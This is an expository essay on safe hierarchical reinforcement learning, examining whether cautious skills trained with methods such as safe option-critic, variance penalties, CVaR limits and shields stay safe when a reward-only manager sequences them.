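# Whether individually safe skills stay safe when a manager combines them

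## Managers, workers and what makes a skill safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns the next state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onwards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to raise these values. It takes safety into account only if someone builds safety into the reward or adds it separately.

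Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a task between two policies. An upper policy, the manager, decides every so often what to do next, and a lower policy, the worker, takes the individual actions to carry that out. Much of the attraction is that the manager has far fewer decisions to make. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds. A 30-second mission then takes 1,000 decisions, but a manager that issues an instruction every 3 seconds makes only 10.

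Some methods for making such systems safe teach the workers caution but give the manager no objective other than reward. Whether this makes the whole system safe depends on what happens when the manager uses cautious skills in sequence. Studying that requires a definition of a skill and an account of what people mean by a safe one.

### Skills, subgoals and the handover

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave the standard formal definition of a skill, which it calls an option. An option has three parts. The start condition (the paper's "initiation set") is the set of states in which the skill may begin. The policy chooses actions while the skill runs. The end condition gives, for each state, the probability that the skill stops there and returns control. In the paper's example, a skill for opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it.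 The skill can start only in states where there is a door, and it ends when the door is open.

An imaginary warehouse robot fetches goods from a cold store. It waits in a corridor. A doorway leads from there into a storage room, and the cold-store door is on the room's far side. The robot's sensors report its position, its speed, whether the cold-store door is open, and where any nearby people or obstacles are. These readings make up the state. The robot has three skills.

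| Skill | Start condition | End condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to the doorway | The robot is anywhere in the corridor or the room | The robot is within half a metre of the doorway |
| Cross the room | The robot is within half a metre of the doorway | The robot is within a metre of the cold-store door |
| Open the cold-store door | The robot is within a metre of the cold-store door, and the door is shut | The door is fully open |

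For each end condition here, the probability of stopping is 1 in the states listed and 0 everywhere else. The conditions depend on position and the door but not on speed, which the robot also measures.

The robot is in the corridor, and the manager picks "drive to the doorway". The worker then sends a steering and speed command ten times a second. After each command the robot is in a new state, and the end condition determines whether the skill continues, as it does in the open corridor. After, say, 120 commands, the robot comes within half a metre of the doorway, the skill ends, and control returns to the manager. For the manager, those 120 steps count as one decision with one (discounted) sum of rewards. The state in which one skill ends and the next begins is the handover state. The manager now picks again from the skills whose start conditions include that state, and "cross the room"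 begins. The trajectory is the full record of states and actions across all the skills, from the corridor to the open cold store.

A skill's start condition limits where a manager can use it. When Sutton and colleagues define taking skill *a* and then skill *b*, they skip *b* if *a* ends outside *b*'s start condition. Many researchers have dropped this restriction. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020) observed in *Options of Interest* that much of the later work on discovering options ignored start conditions because they are hard to learn from data. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) lets every skill start in any state, as does *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), a method for training skills to avoid unpredictable outcomes. Without start conditions, a manager can order the warehouse robot to "cross the room" from the middle of the corridor, and the worker will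 do whatever its policy produces there.

In the other common arrangement, the manager sets a subgoal instead of choosing from a menu of skills. The subgoal is a target state, such as a point on the warehouse floor, which a single worker tries to reach. The worker's policy takes the current state and the subgoal as inputs, and the worker's reward during training is typically the negative of its distance from the target. The manager sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, or when an event such as a low battery calls for one. Bista points out that the manager may set a target the worker cannot reach. Safety is also harder to test, because an engineer can test three skills one at a time but cannot test every point on the floor that the manager might choose.

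### Three meanings of a safe skill

The simplest way to make a skill cautious is to subtract a penalty for collisions from the reward. The worker then maximises the expectation of Σγᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ), where cₜ is 1 if the robot hits something at step t and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for a collision. Suppose λ is 100, and a shortcut close to the shelving carries a 1 in 100 chance of a collision but saves time worth 2 units of reward. The expected penalty is only 1, so the worker takes the shortcut, which is the right choice under its objective. Bista also uses a penalty of 100, and warns that an agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. It may also do so because the designer scaled the penalty badly or because the agent's value estimates are wrong.

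A designer can instead keep the cost out of the reward and maximise expected reward subject to the expected total cost E[Σγᵗcₜ] staying at or below a threshold ξ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this as one of the most popular formulations. Training often uses an adjustable penalty for events such as collisions, which rises while the policy is over the threshold and falls while it is under, so the worker can keep breaking the limit while the penalty is still rising.

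Even after training, the limit applies to the average number of collisions across runs. With a budget of 0.01 collisions per run and no discounting, a skill passes if one run in a hundred ends in a collision, whatever the starting point. It also passes if the robot always collides when it starts from one awkward corner of the corridor and never collides otherwise, as long as only one run in a hundred starts there. The second case is a concern when a manager is added, because the manager's choices affect how often the robot starts from that corner.

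The strictest meaning of "safe" is a hard constraint. In Wachi and colleagues' version, the cost must stay at or below the threshold at every step with probability 1. For the robot, that means no collisions, however much reward it could gain by risking one. Engineers often enforce a hard constraint with a shield, a program between the policy and the motors that blocks or replaces any action that would break the rule. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the shield's model of the world. If that model is wrong about how the robot moves, an action the shield approves may still end in a crash.

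There are gradations between these (Wachi and colleagues list seven formulations, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state), and the choice among them matters in practice. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty, an expected cost limit and a shield in a simulated city in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. The manager had four fixed skills, each of which drove to the next junction in one direction, and all three safety methods acted on the manager's choice among them. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so braking late near pedestrians could fail. All three methods solved the task almost optimally. With safety estimates learned beforehand, the shield led to 99% fewer violations during training than either of the other methods. When it had to learn those estimates during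 training, the reduction was about 80%.

That gap is large, but it comes from a grid world where the safety rules were assumed to be correct and the sensors noise-free. This shield is also a soft constraint. It makes the manager less likely to pick a skill in proportion to the skill's estimated risk, and forbids a skill outright only when its estimated chance of finishing safely is zero.

### Hazards in the state and hazards in the history

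Whichever meaning a designer picks, the cost is usually a function of the current state and action. This works for many hazards. If a person is standing in the doorway, for example, the robot's sensors detect them.

Other harms depend on what happened earlier. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked and lethal at high speed. If the state records only position, it is the same in both cases. Two successive positions give the speed, and three give the acceleration. Cano and colleagues prove that when a rule depends on the last few states, storing them all in a larger current state turns it into an ordinary rule about that state. This takes more memory, because a road with a thousand positions has a million pairs of positions and a billion triples.

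So what a robot can sense partly determines whether a hazard is history-dependent. The wall is a state hazard for the warehouse robot because the robot measures its own speed. Now suppose the cold-store door swings shut by itself a minute after opening, and a food-safety rule lets it stay open for at most ten minutes per shift. The robot can detect whether the door is open but not how long it has been open in total since the shift began, so this hazard is history-dependent. A counter that tracked the total would turn it into a state hazard.

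Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, expect that the current state will often leave out history that safety depends on. They trained a network on stretches of trajectory labelled safe or unsafe, and gave the policy the network's running summary of the past. A policy that saw only the current state could not fully comply with the constraint.

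The options framework makes this harder, especially for workers. Sutton and colleagues allow a skill to use history, but only from the moment it started. It can't use anything that happened under an earlier skill unless the state records it. A door-opening skill may therefore have a complete record of its current run but no information showing that this is the eleventh opening of the shift.

A state can also satisfy every constraint now and still lead to a violation that no action can prevent, a problem unrelated to memory. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the "safe set", the states that currently break no rule, from the "feasible set", the states from which the policy will continue to break none. For example, a robot moving at full speed two metres from a stack of pallets has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.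 The state includes its position and speed, so a test that accounted for braking distance would catch the problem, but one that only checked for collisions would not.

### The question

Suppose every skill is safe on its own, meaning that every possible run from any state in its start condition is safe until the skill ends. If the manager can choose any sequence of skills that the start conditions permit, is the resulting trajectory always safe?

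Low and Kumar define a trajectory as safe only if every segment of it is safe. Testing skills one at a time covers the segments within a single run, but not those that straddle a handover. Ascari and colleagues score a skill's safety by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe and averaging over possible runs. The calculation stops when the skill stops, so whatever happens afterwards has no effect on the score. If each step is checked only for collisions, a skill that delivers the robot to the doorway at full speed, with pallets two metres beyond, can score a perfect 1.

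It also becomes harder to tell which skill is responsible for a failure. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) uses the standard definition from formal verification, in which a safety property is a set of permitted histories and every violation is evident after a finite number of steps. An unsafe trajectory therefore has a first bad step, and some skill was running when it happened, but that skill was not necessarily at fault.

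A sequence of individually safe skills can be unsafe simply because small risks add up. If each skill has a 99% chance of finishing safely whatever came before it, a sequence of twenty has a chance of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Expected costs also add up, so twenty skills that each use a budget of 0.01 use 0.2 in total. A designer who knows how long the sequences get can deal with this by giving each skill a smaller budget. The more interesting question is whether combining skills causes problems beyond this accumulation. That question is clearest for hard constraints, where each skill's allowance is zero and so is the total for all twenty.

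The word "always" matters too, because knowing that most sequences are safe gives little assurance when the manager is reward-only, meaning that its objective contains no safety cost. If a dangerous sequence earns a high reward, training will push the manager towards it.

There are three main views. Jain and colleagues state the most optimistic one, that the whole hierarchy will automatically be safe if every part of it respects the safety conditions. A more guarded view is that safe skills stay safe when combined under conditions a designer can state in advance, for instance that each skill ends only in states where the next can safely start. The third view is that testing skills separately is not enough, because safety is a property of the whole trajectory.

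## How safe option-critic trains cautious skills

*Safe Option-Critic*, which Jain and colleagues released in 2018 and revised for a journal in 2021, states the optimistic view most plainly. In the revised introduction, they claim that a hierarchy with safe parts "would automatically be safe in behaviour" and offer their method as a first step in that direction. In 2018 they had made the narrower claim that skills trained with their penalty lead to risk-averse behaviour overall.

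Individually safe skills stay safe under any manager if the hazards form a fixed list of state–action pairs, such as driving forward while someone stands in the doorway, and no skill would ever produce a listed pair, whatever state it is in. Every step of a trajectory is an action that some skill took in some state, so no step can be on the list, regardless of the order in which the manager runs the skills. An engineer could train such skills once and give them to any manager, including a reward-only one.

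The premise is very hard to meet, though, because each skill has to be safe from every state, including states where nobody would want to start it, and each of those states has to offer at least one safe action. A robot moving at full speed towards pallets it can no longer avoid has no safe action. A lot therefore depends on how close a training method can get to such skills.

### Learning skills and manager together

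Safe option-critic adds one term to option-critic, an algorithm Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016). Most earlier methods picked useful subgoals first and then trained a skill to reach each one. With option-critic, the designer specifies only the number of skills, and the algorithm uses the task reward to train the skills' policies, their end conditions and the manager at the same time.

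The "critic" is the part of the program that estimates values. Write Q(s, w, a) for the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s while running skill w:

Q(s, w, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′, w)

Here r(s, a) is the average immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. U(s′, w) is the value of arriving in s′ with skill w running. If β(s′) is the end condition's probability of stopping the skill there, then

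U(s′, w) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, w) + β(s′) V(s′)

Q(s′, w) is the value of continuing with skill w, averaged over the actions it might take, and V(s′) is the value of letting the manager choose.

During training, a skill becomes more likely to take actions whose value is above its own average in that state. Its end condition becomes more likely to stop it in states where a different skill has a higher expected value. The manager usually picks the skill with the highest Q(s, w) and sometimes picks at random to keep trying alternatives.

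Because U includes V, the value of an action covers what happens both before and after the skill ends. For example, the warehouse robot's "drive to the doorway" skill could learn to arrive at an angle that makes the room quicker to cross. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, which train each skill on its own reward without accounting for that skill's effect on the overall task.

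"The Option-Critic Architecture" tested option-critic in "four rooms", a small grid world from Sutton and colleagues in which narrow hallways connect four rooms. The goal moved after 1,000 episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task), and option-critic recovered faster than two methods without skills. The learned skills tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as special.

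### The penalty on surprises

Jain and colleagues treat a state as unsafe if the outcomes of actions there are highly uncertain. They measure this with the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the critic's estimate before a step and its better-informed estimate afterwards:

δ = r + γU(s′, w) − Q(s, w, a)

If the critic predicts a total reward of 40, and the robot then receives 3 and lands in a state worth 35, the critic's error is δ. With γ at 0.99, δ = 3 + 0.99 × 35 − 40 = −2.35. The critic corrects its estimates by a fraction of each error. Once the estimates are accurate, the errors average zero, but in a noisy environment individual errors still occur, and their mean square measures the noise.

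The idea of steering an agent away from these errors comes from Gehring and Precup's *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (2013). They called a state "controllable" if the effects of actions there are easy to predict, and gave the agent a bonus equal to minus a weight times the average absolute value of δ. They tested this in a grid world with slippery patches, where the reward for a step varied between −12 and 10 but averaged −1, as it did everywhere else. With the bonus, the agent learned faster and its results varied less. Gehring and Precup warned that favoring controllable states can lead the agent away from the best solution.

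Jain and colleagues extended this to skills and used the square instead of the absolute value. The controllability of a skill w in a state s is

C(s, w) = −E[δ²]

and the objective is to maximise the average of

Q(s₀, w₀) + ψC(s₀, w₀)

where s₀ is the state in which an episode starts, w₀ is the first skill the manager picks, and ψ is the weight of the penalty. Setting ψ to 0 gives ordinary option-critic. The term is a penalty and not a hard constraint.

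In the paper's version of four rooms, for example, the unsafe cells give a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 15. An action certain to enter one has an average squared error of about 225. With ψ at 0.1, this error lowers the objective by 22.5, nearly half the reward of 50 for reaching the goal.

Differentiating the objective gives the training rule for the skills. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the skills' policies, each step changes θ in proportion to

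∇log π(a | s, w) · [Q(s, w, a) − Q(s, w)] − ψ ∇log π(a₀ | s₀, w₀) · δ₀²

The first half is the option-critic update, which makes action a more likely if its value is above the skill's average. The second half makes the first action of the episode, a₀, less likely, by an amount that grows with the squared error after that action.

### Where the penalty applies

The penalty changes only the skills' own policies. The end conditions keep the update they had in option-critic. Jain and colleagues derive this from their definition of δ by replacing U(s′, w) with its average over all possible next states. If the critic's values are accurate, δ then equals the reward the agent received minus the average reward for that action. The end conditions don't affect this difference, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to them is zero.

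Unlike the derivation, the program computes δ from the state the agent actually reached, so δ also reflects the luck of landing in a good or bad state. The value of that state depends on the end condition, so the derivation's exact result that end conditions need no safety term is only approximate in the program.

The manager has no safety term either. It is a reward-only manager that ranks skills by Q(s, w), the expected reward without C. Jain and colleagues justify this by assuming that each skill's policy keeps that skill safe, so the manager can maximise reward. The design therefore assumes the optimistic view, and nothing in the algorithm would correct the manager if that view were false.

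The penalty also leaves much of each skill uncovered, because the objective contains C only for the first state and first skill of an episode. Suppose the warehouse robot starts every episode in the same spot in the corridor with "drive to the doorway". If the skill's policy has a separate table entry for each state, the penalty directly affects only the skill's first steering command. "Cross the room" always begins at a handover, so the penalty never applies to its policy.

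Jain and colleagues partly avoid this problem in the four-rooms environment by starting each episode in a random cell, so that many different states serve as the first one. But the variation in total reward comes from surprises at every step of the trajectory. They leave extending the penalty to all the state–skill pairs on the trajectory for future work. Gehring and Precup had applied their bonus to the choice of action in every state, and in one experiment they also made it depend on the controllability of the states that followed.

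### What the experiments found

In the 2021 version of the four-rooms experiment, one of the routes to the goal passes through a patch of "frozen" cells. Ordinary cells give a reward of 0, while frozen cells give a random reward that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 15. (In the 2018 version, the reward in frozen cells was uniform between −15 and 15, a standard deviation of about 8.7.) One time in five, the agent moves in a random direction regardless of the action it chose. Jain and colleagues trained four skills for 500 episodes and repeated the training from scratch 50 times.

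With ψ at 0.1, the total reward varied less than for ordinary option-critic. In test runs, the ordinary agent used both hallways about equally, while the penalised agent favoured the one without frozen cells. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ψ, because Jain and colleagues tuned the two agents' learning rates separately, and the penalised agent's critic had a learning rate five times as high. In a second comparison, they changed only ψ, and 0.1 still gave the highest average reward and markedly reduced the spread in reward.

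Puddle world is a continuous version of the same idea, in which the agent moves around a square with a puddle in the middle. Rewards in the puddle have mean 0 and standard deviation 8. With two skills and ψ at 0.015, the agent visited the puddle less often, and its total reward again varied less over 50 runs. The penalty for entering the puddle was much weaker here, at about 0.015 × 64, or about 1, compared with a goal reward of 50. The best ψ depends on the scale and noise of the rewards, so a designer must search for it again in each new task.

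Jain and colleagues then tested safe option-critic on three Atari games. Their baseline was a neural-network version of option-critic from *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), which penalizes the agent slightly for switching skills so that it doesn't switch too often. They trained four skills on 80 million frames, then averaged scores over 100 test games in each of five runs. Standard deviations are in brackets.

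| ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q\*bert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no penalty) | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

In each game, some value of the weight ψ beats the baseline score. In Ms. Pacman, a weight of 0.10 raised the average score by 19% and cut the standard deviation by 21%. In Q\*bert, a weight of 0.05 raised the average by about 5% and cut the standard deviation by 45%. In Amidar, the weight with the best score gave a slightly larger standard deviation than the baseline (212 against 204), though it was smaller relative to the score. A weight of 0.15 reduced the standard deviation to 169 and still scored a little above the baseline.

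The standard deviation does not fall steadily as the penalty weight increases, as it should if a stronger penalty reliably made the agent more predictable. In Ms. Pacman, it goes up at 0.05, down at 0.10 and 0.15, and up again at 0.25. With only five training runs per setting, some of this variation may be chance.

The Q\*bert column also shows that too strong a penalty lowers the score, by 91% at 0.15 and by 98% at 0.25. Jain and colleagues found that strongly penalised agents explore too little to learn the games well. The standard deviation of 134 is the smallest in that column, but only because the agent does badly every time.

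These figures are all game scores, and Atari games have no agreed list of unsafe states. The evidence about safety is more anecdotal. Jain and colleagues examined games of Ms. Pacman frame by frame and showed a sample in which the penalised agent collects the power pellets that make the ghosts flee, and survives longer than the baseline agent. They interpret this as a sign that the agent has learned where the variability in the reward comes from.

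### From cautious skills to a cautious whole

The experiments give decent evidence that the penalty makes an agent avoid noisy rewards, at least in the two navigation tasks. They give much less evidence that individually safe skills stay safe when a manager combines them.

To begin with, an action can be perfectly predictable and still harmful. Suppose a worker knocks the same box off the same shelf on every trip. If the designer gave broken boxes a cost in the reward, the critic learns to expect that cost, δ goes to zero and the penalty vanishes, which leaves only the ordinary expected cost. If the designer forgot about boxes, the damage affects neither half of the objective. Meanwhile the penalty does discourage a route on which the robot sometimes earns a surprise bonus, because a pleasant surprise has the same square as an unpleasant one. Neither problem can arise in four rooms or puddle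 world, where the unsafe regions differ from the rest only in how noisy their reward is. (Variance is only one of the risk measures that a designer could apply to skills.)

Even if unpredictability were the right measure, the results would describe a complete system whose skills and manager trained together. Jain and colleagues never replaced the manager, and the skills depended on it. Since U includes V, each skill learned which actions work well given what that particular manager tends to do next. A direct test of the claim would keep the skills fixed, move the goal so that the shortest route crosses the frozen cells, and train a new reward-only manager. If the agent still took a longer route around those cells, that would be good evidence that the skills themselves are cautious.

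The closest thing to such evidence is a set of plots showing each of the four skills' preferred action in every cell of the grid, and the results are mixed. The skills trained with the penalty mostly steer away from the frozen hallway, while ordinary skills don't distinguish between the two hallways, so the penalty did change the individual skills. But Jain and colleagues observe that each skill captures safety for only some states, and that the combined policy is more reasonable than any single skill.

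So part of the safety in four rooms came from the manager, which ran each skill where that skill behaved well. The manager's objective had no term for safety, and a manager with a different reward might run the same skills where they behave badly. Combined skills are certain to stay safe if each one is safe from every state, but the skills in these plots do not meet that condition.

Jain and colleagues concede a related limit, that their skills can start anywhere, and suggest studying restricted start conditions for safety. Such restrictions might help a good deal here. If a skill is reliable only in the two left-hand rooms, a start condition could keep the manager from starting it elsewhere.

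Jain and colleagues also mention that the Atari version can compute δ over several steps but stops the calculation when the skill ends, so a surprise that develops across a handover is only partly counted. They leave longer calculations at the manager's level to future work. They also propose starting with a small ψ, so that the agent explores early, and raising it over time.

### What later work adds

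Safe option-critic is old for the field, and recent work has changed our understanding of option-critic, the algorithm it builds on. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) studied why option-critic performs better in the four-rooms grid when it has more skills. Because the grid is small, they could work out the best actions in every cell and check each skill against them. They call a skill "necrotic" in a cell if it has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there.

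On average, a skill was necrotic in about 59% of cells. This happens because the training setup magnifies small differences between actions. In the original settings, an action that looks slightly better than average after one try can immediately receive nearly all the probability. The skill then almost never tries anything else, so a mistaken early estimate goes uncorrected.

Adding skills did not improve the average skill, which was necrotic in 59% of cells with either one skill or eight. But the share of cells in which every skill was necrotic fell from 59% to 4%, and the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 960 to 221. Performance improved because the skills failed in different places, so the manager could often choose one that worked. With eight skills, however, it still picked a necrotic one in 43% of cells even though a better one was available.

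These failures concern reaching the goal, not avoiding hazards, and Liu and Jing did not test safe option-critic. Their finding still matters for the inference from parts to whole, because it shows that a trained hierarchy can do well while most of its skills are poor in most places. A system's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about any single skill. The same kind of lock-in could well have occurred in Jain and colleagues' four-rooms experiment. Jain and colleagues used a learning rate for the skills that was 25 times smaller, but they used the same setting for how sharply a skill favours its best-looking action, and their reward for reaching the goal was 50 times larger than in Liu and Jing's version with a reward only at the goal.

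Liu and Jing also found that the learned end conditions contributed little. When they forced every skill to stop after one step, adding skills still improved the agent in almost exactly the same way. They proved that an end condition trained only to maximise reward either is equivalent to always stopping or can block useful exploration. Safe option-critic trains its end conditions by the same rule, except that the Atari version adds a switching cost. If its skills in four rooms also stopped almost immediately, the manager was in effect choosing a skill at every step, and the experiment had little to do with long-running skills.

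Lin and Brown (2026) test the optimistic view more directly in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* by training a new manager on top of existing skills. They start with comparisons in which people say which of two stretches of behaviour they prefer. These people have different goals but share a dislike of unsafe behaviour. A model learns a range of skills from the comparisons, and the manager then learns to combine the skills for a new task, using only the reward for that task. Lin and Brown reason, much as Jain and colleagues did, that a combination of skills should be safe because every skill reflects the shared safety criteria.

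In their experiments, this led to far lower safety costs than training directly on the task reward, and task performance was close to that of methods with access to the true safety signal. This is better evidence than anything in the safe option-critic experiments, because the manager was new and had no safety term. However, it shows only that costs were lower, which is not enough to justify the word "automatically".

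The setup also suits the claim because Lin and Brown define safety by a set of unsafe state–action pairs. If every skill avoids those pairs everywhere, any combination of the skills is also safe. The limit on the cold-store door depends on history, so it does not fit that definition.

They also examined the alternative of learning a single reward from the comparisons and adding it to the task reward. The results depended heavily on the weight given to each reward, and tuning ψ poses a similar problem. The results were also much worse when most of the comparisons came from people with one particular goal, because the learned reward then favoured that goal as well as safety.

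Researchers have also continued to develop variance penalties, though largely for agents without skills. For example, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) apply one to a single policy in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* and again test it in puddle world.

The recent method closest to safe option-critic's setting puts the safety term in the manager. Ascari and colleagues use a shield that reweights the manager's choice among fixed skills. They cite safe option-critic as earlier work but do not compare their method with it. On the larger of their two maps, which has a permanent no-go zone and pedestrians who appear only during school hours, the shield reduced violations during training by 87% compared with the same agent without it, even though it had to learn its safety estimates during that training. On the smaller map, their shield, which evaluates whole skills, led to 75% fewer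 violations than a shield that checks one action at a time, or 98% fewer when its estimates were learned beforehand.

Ascari and colleagues' safety estimate for a skill in a given state depends on the skill and the environment but not on the manager. An engineer could therefore reuse the estimate after replacing the manager, even though the new manager visits different states. In safe option-critic, by contrast, the values that shape each skill depend on the manager's later choices. But Ascari and colleagues take the skills as given and leave learning safe skills to future work, while Jain and colleagues set out to solve that problem.

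## Other ways to build caution into skills

Safe option-critic penalises surprises only at the first step of an episode. Researchers have also trained skills using other measures of risk, applied to the total reward or loss over an entire episode. In three of these methods, the manager trains on the same measure as the workers, so they provide weak evidence about cautious workers under a manager that ignores safety. Lin and Brown's crowd-preference experiments provide more direct evidence about that case.

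### Skills that take risks when behind

Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016), in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, replaced expected reward with the probability of reaching a target. Their agent maximises

P(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ≥ β)

where T is the time limit and β is a total reward that the designer sets. Under this objective a narrow miss is as bad as a disaster, and nothing above β is worth any extra risk.

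The best action now depends on how much reward the agent has already collected, so Mankowitz and colleagues add the running total to the state. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the total has reached β, and 0 otherwise. The running total includes rewards earned under earlier skills, so it gives workers a little of the history that they usually can't see in the options framework.

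Each skill also has a number that controls how boldly it acts. After the manager picks a skill, the program draws the number from a distribution that depends on the state. Training adjusts both the manager's choices and these distributions to raise the probability of reaching β.

The experiments used a football simulation in which a striker faces a goalkeeper for up to 150 time steps. The striker had three skills: moving to the ball, shooting and dribbling. Mankowitz and colleagues trained the boldness number only for dribbling, where it set the power of each kick. When the striker started a goal behind, it learned to kick hard and run at the goal. It scored about 74 times in 100 test episodes and lost the ball to the goalkeeper 21 times. When it started a goal ahead, it dribbled slowly and stood on the ball once it had passed the target. It scored about once and lost the ball to the goalkeeper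 7 times.

A striker trained on ordinary expected reward also started a goal behind, and scored fewer than 2 goals per 100 episodes. It instead collected the small rewards that the designers had attached to dribbling and moving towards the ball.

The method makes skills sensitive to risk, but not necessarily safe. The losing striker takes more risks because its objective rewards them. A warehouse robot with the same objective would drive carefully when ahead of its delivery target and might drive recklessly when behind.

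### A limit on the worst tenth of episodes

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, minimised the average loss over all episodes while keeping the average loss over the worst 10% at or below a threshold ζ. The average loss over a given worst share of cases is called the conditional value at risk.

The method addresses small errors in how simulators model the real world. In each training episode, the program draws uncertain quantities, such as the robot's weight and the friction of the ground, from a distribution. An episode can therefore fall in the worst tenth because of unfavourable physics as well as bad luck.

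To train with this limit, Hiraoka and colleagues write it as

v + E[max(0, C − v)] / ε ≤ ζ

where C is the total loss in an episode, ε is 0.1, and v is a cut-off that training adjusts. The state includes a budget that starts at v and shrinks with every cost. If the agent finishes the episode over budget, it pays an extra cost in proportion to the overspend, and this extra cost gets heavier for as long as the agent breaks the limit. The budget carries over from one skill to the next. The skills, their end conditions and the manager all train on the combined cost.

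The tests used three simulated robots: a running "cheetah", a two-legged walker, and a one-legged hopper that had to get past a slippery block. Hiraoka and colleagues compared their method with skills trained only for average performance, only for the worst physics, or only for the worst tenth of episodes. They set ζ to the best result that any of these alternatives achieved on its worst tenth of episodes. In results averaged over 36 training runs, their method met that limit in every environment and had better average performance than the two methods trained only for bad cases.

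In these experiments the cost was the negative of the task reward, so a fall mattered only because it lost reward. The cheetah learned one skill for running and another for steadying its body, and it used the steadying skill mainly when the physics was unusual. Its robustness therefore depended on the manager switching skills at the right time, which counts against the view that individually safe skills are enough. A new manager with the same two skills might never choose the steadying one.

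### Variance across handovers

Jain and Precup, in *Learning Options using Constrained Return Variance*, dealt with the main gap in safe option-critic, which they had helped to develop. They penalise the variance of the total reward over the whole episode. If σ is the variance of the total reward from a given state, skill and action onwards, then

σ(s, w, a) = E[δ² + γ²σ(s′, w′, a′)]

where δ is the critic's error on this step, and s′, w′ and a′ are the next state, skill and action. Applying the equation repeatedly gives δ₀² + γ²δ₁² + γ⁴δ₂² and so on, averaged over trajectories. Every surprise counts, including those at and after a handover.

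The skills, the end conditions and the manager each get a safety term. A skill becomes more likely to stop in states where it has higher variance than the alternatives, and the manager favours skills with a high value of Q − ψσ.

The squared errors can be added without a term for how one error relates to the next because the critic's values already take into account what the current skills and manager will do later. If those values are accurate, an error at one step doesn't help predict the next. A new manager changes the values and therefore the errors, so an engineer can't measure each skill's share of the variance once and then add up the shares under a different manager.

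As a simplification, the published algorithm also estimates future reward and future variance separately when a skill ends. It bases the reward on the next skill with the highest value and the variance on the next skill with the lowest variance, even if these are different skills. No single available skill may then have both the estimated reward and the estimated variance.

The penalty greatly reduced the spread in total reward over 50 training runs in the four-rooms grid, which had a patch of random rewards in one hallway. Jain and Precup gave the penalised and ordinary agents the same learning rates, so this is a cleaner comparison than the main one for safe option-critic. They also tested 25 trained agents of each kind, running 100 episodes from every cell. The penalised agents' total reward varied less, and sample routes went around the patch.

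They then tested the penalty on a simulated cheetah and a humanoid learning to stand up, and results became more consistent across 10 training runs. Jain and Precup, in *Safe Hierarchical Policy Optimization using Constrained Return Variance in Options*, added a four-legged "ant" to these tests. However, the penalty targets how much one trained agent's reward varies between episodes, not how much results vary between training runs. Only the four-rooms test directly measured variation between episodes.

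*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) divides risk-aware reinforcement learning into methods that apply a "static" risk measure to the whole return and methods that build up a "nested" one step by step. Target probability, conditional value at risk and return variance are all static here. A good score on any of them describes the manager and workers together. Making only the manager cautious would not be enough, because, as *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a robot can accelerate dangerously on its way to a safe subgoal.

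### A manager that can choose only safe skills

Lin and Brown trained a reward-only manager on skills learned from people's comparisons of behaviour. They give conditions under which any combination of those skills is safe. Suppose each person's score for a trajectory is the reward for their own goal minus a penalty K for every unsafe state–action pair. If K is greater than 2L times the largest possible goal reward per step, where L is the length of the trajectory, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one.

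A model then sorts the comparisons by apparent goal and learns a separate score for each goal. With unlimited data, every score also ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones. A skill that maximises such a score therefore avoids unsafe pairs whenever a safe trajectory exists. The manager can only choose among these skills, so it can pursue any reward without producing an unsafe pair.

Real skills are imperfect, so Lin and Brown also bound the expected number of violations when skills fall short of optimal. If each skill's expected score is within δ of the best possible, and the manager uses at most m skills in an episode, the bound is mδ/K. With δ = 0.5, K = 10 and m = 20, that is one violation per episode. In their experiments the manager could switch skills at every step, which makes m large and the bound loose.

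The argument has two weak points. It relies on the condition "whenever a safe trajectory exists", but an earlier skill may hand over a robot that can no longer stop in time. The bound also assumes that a skill performs as well from a handover state as from other states, but another skill may have left the robot in an unfamiliar state.

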